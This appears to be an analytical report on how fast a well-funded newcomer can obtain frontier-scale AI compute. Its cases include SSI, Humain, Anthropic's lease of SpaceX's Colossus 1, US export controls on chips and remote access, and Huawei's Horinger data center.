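Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. By April 2025, investors had valued the company at $32 billion, and Google had agreed to sell it significant quantities of TPUs, chips that Google had originally kept for its own use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Nvidia also invested in SSI, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025).

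In July 2026, Nvidia announced another investment in SSI and said the lab would get access to Vera Rubin systems that increase its compute tenfold (Nvidia, 2026). Neither company gave a delivery date or said how much compute SSI already had, so the deal could bring SSI to the frontier or leave it well short.

Nvidia made the deal after SSI gave it a rare look at its closely guarded research. This suggests that a supplier may consider whether a newcomer is likely to become important, as well as whether it can pay. That would favor labs with famous founders and make it harder for buyers to get a deal if they have to keep their plans secret or have nothing impressive to show.

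Nvidia owns part of all three labs, but a newcomer may not have to sell it shares to get chips. Nvidia invests in many AI companies and picks the ones it expects to grow, which would be attractive customers even without its money. Reflection rented its compute from SpaceX, and none of the reports of that deal describes SpaceX as an investor. But Nvidia's backing may have reassured SpaceX that a young company could keep up payments of $1.8 billion a year.

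### Humain, a state-backed buyer

Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund of about $1 trillion, backs it. Humain immediately announced a partnership with Nvidia that would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and aim for several hundred thousand, with 500 MW of capacity, within five years. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that he expected Nvidia to treat Saudi Arabia better than other foreign countries but still put American customers such as Alphabet and Amazon first.

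By August 2025, Humain was building its first data centers, in Riyadh and Dammam. It planned to open them in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW each (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025)). Humain needed US government permission for the chips, and in November 2025 the government authorised up to 35,000 GB300s. That month, Humain raised its target to as many as 600,000 GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Saudi Gazette reported that the company received a shipment of Nvidia chips in December.

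Around September 2026, Humain launched a cloud service running on B300s, and customers were already using more than 90% of it, Middle East AI News reported. The launch came about 16 months after the first announcement, and the wait for the export licence accounts for at most the first six. It also came up to nine months after the December chip shipment, though some customers were evidently using the service before the launch.

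The cloud is also small compared with Humain's plans. Humain expects it to reach about 35 MW by mid-2027, or 7% of the 500 MW it first announced as a target for 2030. Based on SemiAnalysis's figure for power per GB300, 35 MW is enough for about 17,000 chips, close to the 18,000 in the first purchase. If those are the same chips, Humain will have taken two years to bring its entire first order into use. It may have more capacity elsewhere, since it also builds data centers for large tenants.

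Humain had its government's support, a chip maker eager to sell to it, and more money behind it than any other newcomer. It still took more than a year to open its first Nvidia cloud, over twice the six-month limit for short notice. These reports contain no evidence that a larger budget would have made much difference.

### What the cases can show

Each wait in the table runs from the first public contract or, for xAI, from the start of the 122 days, so it excludes earlier negotiations.

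| Buyer | Start | Compute usable | Wait | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | about 1 May 2024 | about 1 September 2024, not all at full power | 4 months | 100,000 H100s |
| Reflection AI | June 2026 | from June or July 2026 | days to weeks | probably 17,000 to 41,000 GB300s |
| Thinking Machines Lab | March 2026 | early 2027 (planned) | about 10 to 12 months | at least 1 GW when complete |
| SSI, Nvidia deal | July 2026 | not disclosed | unknown | ten times its earlier compute |
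| Humain | May 2025 | about September 2026 | about 16 months | about 35 MW by mid-2027 |

Five buyers are too few for a meaningful average, and they are not a random sample, because companies announce the clusters they get and their suppliers help publicize them. For example, in the best-known tour of Colossus 1, *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, Kennedy writes that his site normally works independently but that Supermicro, which built many of the servers, sponsored the article. Google Cloud also announced that a new AI lab, Mirendil, could get "critical compute very quickly" by using both TPUs and Nvidia chips, but did not say how much or how quickly.

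The Memphis power figures are more trustworthy than the 122-day figure because they come from a utility that was accountable to the city council and did not sell chips.

A buyer that looked for 30,000 GPUs and gave up has no cluster to announce, and admitting the failure could frighten its investors. It might settle for a smaller model or sell itself to a company that has compute. Any estimate of a newcomer's chances depends heavily on how many such buyers there were. If five others failed, half of all attempts succeeded, but if 50 failed, only one in 11 did.

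No named company is clearly known to have had billions of dollars ready and failed to get a cluster purely for lack of supply. There is weaker evidence that this happens: some startups could not find enough compute to lease, and Gavin Baker says some companies could not find clusters of 1,024 GPUs or more. But these companies are anonymous, so we can't tell whether they had the money for a frontier-scale cluster or would have accepted a three-year contract. The closest named case is Humain, which was delayed but did not fail.

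xAI bought its first 100,000 GPUs and Humain placed its first order before the 2026 shortage, when H100 rental prices were falling. A company that repeated xAI's purchase in late 2026 would wait 14 to 40 weeks for new Blackwell systems, while xAI completed its entire project in 17 weeks.

Of the three labs that signed contracts in 2026, only Reflection is known to have received its chips within six months. It did so by renting part of a cluster that SpaceX had already built, while Thinking Machines ordered systems that Nvidia had not yet delivered.

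## How Anthropic leased an existing cluster within a month

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had leased all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI opened in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company expected access within the month to more than 300 MW of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. A training run of 10^26 operations takes less than a seventh of that number of H100s. This lease is the strongest evidence that money can buy frontier-scale compute in weeks.

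Anthropic got the Colossus 1 cluster quickly because its chips were already running. The same announcement listed the company's other large deals, which were mostly for capacity that suppliers still had to build. Amazon, for example, was to deliver nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026.

Outsiders could not observe when Anthropic started using the site. Epoch AI lists 1 June, but this is an assumption based on the announcement. SpaceX's accounts are better evidence. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, and that Bloomberg later identified this customer as Anthropic. SpaceX's other published figures imply that this share was about $1.5 billion. Two months at the full rent would have cost $2.5 billion, and SpaceX charged less while it was handing over the capacity. Anthropic was therefore probably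 using a large part of the capacity by the end of June.

### Why Anthropic needed compute so quickly

Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year. In the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, chief executive Dario Amodei said on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. At that rate, usage tripled in three months, compared with growth by a factor of about 1.8 under the plan. If compute per user stayed the same, Anthropic needed nearly 70% more compute for its customers at the end of March than it had planned.

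Anthropic's limits on how much customers could use Claude had been frustrating them. As soon as it announced the lease, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying subscribers and removed a restriction that applied at peak hours. It also raised the limits for developers who build Claude into their own products. A new data center would have come too late for these customers, who could switch to a competitor in the meantime.

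### How the terms changed between May and October

Anthropic's announcement did not mention a price, but SpaceX disclosed one two weeks later in the first prospectus for its share sale. Under the clause reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. The lease now also covered part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add GB200s there during June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX's final prospectus put the total at about 325,000 GPUs.

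Reports conflict on how soon either side could end the lease, partly because the terms changed. Every version requires 90 days' notice, but the versions differ on the earliest date a side can give it.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Payment | Earliest date for notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | – | – |
| 20 May | SpaceX's first prospectus | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | no initial period mentioned |
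| 28 May | Musk's post on X | – | after 180 days |
| 1 June | SpaceX's amended prospectus | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | after three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | about $3.1 billion a month from December | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |

*Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) quotes Musk calling the arrangement a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Read literally, this would bind both sides for at least 270 days. The amended prospectus allowed notice after three months, so the lease could end after about 180 days. Musk's 180 days may include both the initial three months and the notice period. The prospectus is the better source because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there.

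Under the June terms, Anthropic's firm commitment was about six months' rent, or at most $7.5 billion. News reports valued the deal at nearly $45 billion, assuming it would last the full three years. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back.

The lease then grew. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The version Anthropic filed in October raised it to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December, when the monthly payment would reach about $3.1 billion, two and a half times the June rate.

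Anthropic had to give up some flexibility for this. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that the first agreement can now end no earlier than early April 2027, and the second no earlier than the end of May. On the June terms, Anthropic could have left by early November 2026. SpaceX can also leave on the 2027 dates, which may come before Anthropic's long-term capacity is ready.

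### What Anthropic and Google pay

Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $5.30 per GPU-hour, averaged over 325,000 GPUs of different types. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing capacity of 276,000 H100s. If the other 105,000 GPUs are GB200s, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, Anthropic was renting the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, at $3.40 an hour each. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April. Anthropic therefore seems to have paid at least a quarter more than the market rate, which fits its statement to investors that short-term compute costs significantly more.

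In the third quarter, Customer B paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion, and Anthropic reported spending $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. The two companies may account for the payments differently, but the match suggests that SpaceX supplied nearly all of that compute. If so, even Anthropic found only one large source of compute on short notice.

Google also rents from SpaceX, although it designs its own AI chips and owns more compute than almost anyone. It pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's average. Google is probably renting newer chips, since large customers were paying SpaceX $10 to $12 per GPU-hour for Blackwells in the autumn.

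### Why so large a cluster was free

SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three data center campuses working together, including Colossus 1. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), a Bloomberg article based on anonymous sources, reports that delays on the connections to the other two campuses made this difficult. Those campuses were more than ten miles away, and the network equipment was ageing. The old equipment was probably the bigger problem, because the capacity of a connection affects training much more than its length.

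The mix of chip generations at Colossus 1 made the problem worse, since the other campuses mostly have Blackwells. In the simplest kind of training, every GPU does an equal share of each step, and the faster ones wait for the slowest. For example, 100,000 H100s and 100,000 chips twice as fast should together do the work of 300,000 H100s, but with equal shares they do the work of only 200,000. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but that complicates the software.

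SpaceX also had more compute than it was using. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that the number of Grok users never grew enough to fill Colossus 1. The Information reported that SpaceX's AI business was using only 11% of its chips' potential. It is unclear how much of the unused capacity was due to a lack of users and how much to inefficient software.

Constantin writes that SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 because it could not make the site work for its own models, not because it had compute to spare. But both could be true. A company that badly needed compute would have found a use for 220,000 GPUs, even if it could not link them to its other sites. SpaceX was already training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and told investors that it wanted to "monetize unused compute capacity".

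The timing also helped Anthropic. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and idle chips would have looked bad in its accounts. Axios reported that the lease would save SpaceX from writing down the chips' value by billions of dollars. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from these rentals by November.

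### Whether the cluster was suitable for training

Anthropic said Colossus 1 would provide capacity for its Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses the site to run its models rather than train them. The problems Bloomberg described matter much less for running models, because a small group of GPUs can answer a user without waiting for the rest of the cluster.

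The lease therefore doesn't directly show that a company can lease a cluster and train a frontier model on it within a month. It may still have helped Anthropic's training, because a company with several clusters can serve its users from one and train on the chips this frees in the others. A newcomer has no other cluster, so the one it leases must be suitable for training.

Colossus 1 was probably suitable, at least for a run of 10^26 operations. xAI began training models there in 2024, and Bloomberg's report is mainly about the difficulty of combining the site with others. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could finish such a run in about ten days. 29,000 H100s could do it in 100 days, so a tenant could use only part of the site and choose a block of identical chips to avoid the problem of mixed generations.

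A run of 10^27 operations would take about 105 days even on the whole of Colossus 1 at 40% utilisation, and a tenant would have to get all the cluster's mixed chips to work together efficiently.

### Whether a newcomer could get a similar lease

Anthropic was already an established AI company. Rijo reports that it had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the June rent of $3.75 billion a quarter was 22% of that. Its engineers had trained and run models on three kinds of chip, and it had enough paying customers to use 220,000 GPUs as soon as it got them.

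A newcomer would need much less. At Anthropic's average price, 29,000 GPUs for 180 days would cost about $660 million. The newcomer's credit might also matter less to SpaceX than to a provider that still had to build the cluster. Providers usually want a tenant for four years because their lenders do, but SpaceX already had the chips and asked for a short lease. A newcomer that could pay six months' rent in advance would have met the June terms.

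SpaceX's opinion of the tenant might be a bigger obstacle. In February 2026, Musk publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic". He met its senior leaders about a week before the deal and later said he was impressed. He was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which gave him a reason to help Anthropic. OpenAI could have offered as much money for Colossus 1, but SpaceX might well have refused.

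Two smaller companies also got compute from SpaceX. Reflection AI was still training its models when it signed its lease in June, according to Axios, so a tenant does not need Anthropic's revenue. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Cursor, a software company, agreed in April 2026 to work with SpaceX on AI models in return for GPU capacity, and gave SpaceX the option to buy the company at a set price. SpaceX later signed an agreement to merge with Cursor. A newcomer could make a similar deal, but it might lose its independence.

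All four tenants rented from SpaceX, which was unusual in having far more chips than its own AI products needed. Most other owners of large clusters needed theirs for customers or their own models. Anthropic would probably have had to wait much longer if Grok had been as popular as Claude.

SpaceX may have more clusters to rent out. It had installed about 1.7 GW of compute by the end of September 2026, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year and about 10 GW more in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Musk's construction forecasts are often too optimistic, but even a tenth of the capacity he expected to add in 2027 would be enough for 25 clusters of 40 MW. However, existing tenants may take the new capacity before newcomers can, as Anthropic did when it expanded its lease.

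In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce. SpaceX had a reason to exaggerate, since it was arguing at the time that its business did not depend on Anthropic. The claim was first tested in late November, when SpaceX had to look for a new tenant for some of Anthropic's chips.

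### The 50,000 H200s on offer for early 2027

Anthropic will not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, according to a SemiAnalysis note reported in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX is offering the cluster for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market price at the time. Earlier in November, Musk responded to reports that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027. He said SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back, but that the opposite might happen.

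An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so at 40% utilisation it also performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. For 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the cluster would cost and produce:

50,000 GPUs × 2,400 hours × $5 = $600 million

50,000 GPUs × 2,400 hours × 1.44 × 10^18 = 1.7 × 10^26 operations

That is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, though probably less than the best ones did. Even at 25% utilisation, a team would get 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The rent is high for the chips' speed, since H100s were renting for $2.74 in October, but that price is for much smaller groups of GPUs.

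A newcomer with $600 million on 5 December 2026 could not start training immediately. If the H200s are part of the agreement that neither side can end alone before early April 2027, the newcomer would wait four months for them and finish a 100-day run in mid-July. It would have the compute within six months, but training the model would take longer. The chips may become free sooner if they are under a separate contract, or if Anthropic and SpaceX agree to end the agreement earlier.

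SpaceX might also refuse to rent out the cluster for only 100 days. Under terms like Anthropic's in June, with an initial three months and 90 days' notice, the newcomer would have to pay for at least 180 days, or $1.08 billion. It could use the extra 80 days for experiments before the final run, which would help a team that had never trained a model of this size.

The newcomer would need to check the network before signing. The SemiAnalysis note describes the H200s as one cluster, but there is no public information about how SpaceX connected them or how well the connections work. Colossus 1 contains H200s, so these chips may be in the building whose ageing network caused problems for SpaceX. If only 25,000 of the H200s could train together, a run of 10^26 operations would take 116 days at 40% utilisation.

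The newcomer would still need data, software and staff to use a good cluster. At the 60 tokens per parameter that Nesov assumed for Anthropic's models, 1.7 × 10^26 operations would train a model that uses about 690 billion parameters for each token, on about 41 trillion tokens. The newcomer would have to collect and filter that much text before the lease began, because every idle day would cost $6 million. For reinforcement learning, it would also need tasks for the model to practise and a way to grade the results. It would need engineers who could keep tens of thousands of GPUs working together when some failed. Anthropic already had all of this when it leased Colossus 1.

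## Buyers with money but without permission

Anthropic could lease Colossus 1 as soon as SpaceX agreed. A Chinese AI company needs both a willing seller and the US government's permission to buy the best chips. This creates a natural experiment in which companies have money and skilled engineers but restricted access to compute.

The experiment is imperfect because Chinese companies also have less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But a training run of 10^26 operations costs a few hundred million dollars at most, so a lack of money is unlikely to be stopping the larger Chinese companies.

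### American export controls in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. An exporter needs a licence to supply them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The H100, H200, B200 and B300 are all powerful enough to need one. Even permitted chips may not arrive. Nvidia, for example, could fill very little of a $70 billion Chinese order.

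Until November 2026, the controls covered chip shipments but not rentals. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reported that these rentals had no customer caps, even for Blackwells, and that cloud providers did not publish how much computing capacity Chinese companies used.

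### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this freedom with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data center outside the United States starts serving such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

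Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. A company under the threshold can therefore run models and do small experiments, but it can't train a frontier model. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers, so a company can't stay under it by splitting a training run across connected sites.

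BIS decides on applications case by case. A data center already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see.

Parts of the rule may change, since it is interim and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis expected Congress to add further restrictions and named two bills, RASA and MATCH.

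### Huawei's data center in Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, provides the best measurement of what a Chinese company can build under these controls. It studies a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus is probably one of the largest AI data centers in the country, since Epoch AI's broad search found only two others that were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

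Cottier and Bye first used satellite images to estimate the campus's power from its cooling equipment. They left out one of the three zones, where the buildings look nearly the same as the others but have far fewer cooling towers. The other two zones had four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Three of the four buildings were running. The evidence included water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured "ghosts" that appear around turning fans in satellite images.

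They then estimated which chips each building held from the models available when it opened, assuming that Huawei's chips take four months to get from sale to use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the campus has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

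The table compares the campus with SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. The Horinger dates and power figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW in August 2026 | 946 MW in June 2026 |
| Computing capacity in H100s | 81,000 | about 1.1 million |
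| Power per H100 of capacity | 2.1 kilowatts | 0.8 kilowatts |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Huawei's Horinger site, although SpaceX started work 16 months later. At the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much power for the same amount of computing.

The estimate depends on some indirect evidence. For example, Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, but that figure was reported for the whole Horinger development area, not for Huawei's campus. Its cost estimate of $6.4 billion works out to almost the same amount per megawatt as at American sites, so it is weak evidence of what Huawei actually paid.

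Despite the gap, Horinger is big enough for frontier training by the standards of 2026. At 40% utilisation, chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 36 days. At 25%, which may be more realistic with less mature software, the run would take 57 days. Both figures assume that all three buildings can work on one model, but Huawei's campus probably serves many customers.

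Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

### How much of the gap comes from the rules

A shortage of electricity does not explain the gap. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid expansion of power generation as its main strength in AI. Buildings are not the main problem either. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, about 43% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States.

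China's share of the chips is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, so China has received about 14% as much. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because many data centers do no AI work and Chinese chips need more power. Still, a country short of buildings or electricity would show the opposite pattern.

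Chinese factories cannot make up the difference. Huawei will produce roughly a 25th as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. More money may not help much for now. China has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centers, with 80% of the chips made in China, but limited chip production could delay the project beyond its 2028 target, according to *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026).

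American rules also contribute to this domestic shortage by limiting Huawei's access to foreign memory and holding back its manufacturing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives a 99-fold gap, which matches its forecast that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's. It is hard to say how much smaller the gap would be without the rules, because Nvidia was ahead before they began.

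The effect of restricting sales is easier to estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. All the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the three million. Nvidia would still have had to find memory and packaging for the H200s during a shortage.

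The same article claims, less convincingly, that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. On Epoch AI's figures, a 25-fold increase would be enough to match Nvidia's output in 2026.

Restricted chips have also reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nanos and colleagues put the amount of restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.1 million H100s, within Epoch AI's range.

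### What Chinese labs have trained anyway

Chinese labs have kept producing strong models. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier and cite GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both open-weight models. Parekh is more cautious. He puts the American lead before November 2026 at three to six months and suggests it could grow to nine.

A lead of three to six months is much smaller than the hardware gap would suggest. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a lab with a 14th of the compute should be about 18 months behind. The lead is smaller partly because a single training run doesn't need the largest data center in the world, and partly because Chinese companies had other help. Parekh lists smuggled chips, chips rented outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers used to train their own. The US government and American AI companies acted against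 all three in November, so models released before then show what labs could do under leaky controls.

There is less evidence about what these buyers can do with Chinese chips alone. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but will train on domestic ones at extra cost when they have to.

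Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines the claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, they would equal 38,000 H100s. In 100 days they could perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, or 8 × 10^25 at 25%. That would have been enough for a run near the bottom of the frontier range, if Meituan's engineers could keep the hardware working.

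Legal restrictions have made compute slower and more expensive for Chinese labs to get, but have not cut them off completely. The same restrictions would probably hurt a newcomer in another country more. Chinese labs can use Huawei chips instead, and few other countries have a company that makes AI chips in comparable numbers.

### Licences for the Gulf and other countries

Buyers in the Gulf also need licences, though the US government has been more willing to grant them. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up with someone else.

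For the five added countries, the requirement doesn't apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Two buyers could therefore offer Nvidia the same price for chips to install in Singapore, and only the one without a US headquarters or parent would have to wait for BIS approval.

The wait for a licence can be long. Humain received its licence about six months after it announced its partnership with Nvidia. The review itself may have been shorter, since Humain could have announced the partnership before applying. But a less favoured buyer might wait longer, and even six months would use up a newcomer's entire time limit.

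A licence can give one company access to more compute than another gets from years of construction. Humain is licensed to buy 35,000 GB300s, which have the capacity of roughly 87,500 H100s, at about 2.5 H100s each. That is slightly more than Huawei had running at Horinger almost three years after clearing the land.

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a faster procedure for repeat buyers. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* allowed the agency to approve a foreign data center in advance, so that exporters did not need a separate licence for every shipment. This helps established operators more than newcomers, which have to pass the first review before they can receive anything.

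### How sellers check large customers

All these rules depend on what Sastry, Heim and colleagues call excludability. Chips are physical objects, so whoever controls them can stop others from using them. Nobody can do the same with a published algorithm or model, because anyone who has a copy can make more. A chip seller has little control over a chip after delivery, but a cloud provider keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run.

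The November rule makes sellers responsible for applying this control. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by companies or people in the restricted countries. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely true, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. A seller has good reason to refuse a newcomer that won't disclose its owners.

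These duties are narrower than a general identity check. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government still needs such a scheme because it can't otherwise know how Chinese companies are using American compute.

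Sellers also run checks that the law doesn't require, because lenders look at a large tenant's finances and Nvidia asks who will use its chips. An ordinary American startup should be able to pass these checks, but they take time. They are harder to pass for a buyer whose money has no clear source or that can't explain what it wants the compute for.

Small rentals get much less attention. Eight H100s for a day cost about $530 at the October price of $2.74 an hour, too little to justify a long investigation. Renting 29,000 H100s for a hundred days would cost $190 million, and the cluster would be 38 times the size at which the remote-access rule begins to apply. Its owner would probably negotiate the contract in person, with lawyers and perhaps a lender. The owner would also have to move other customers or change its own plans to make room, so many people would know about the buyer before it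 used any of the chips.
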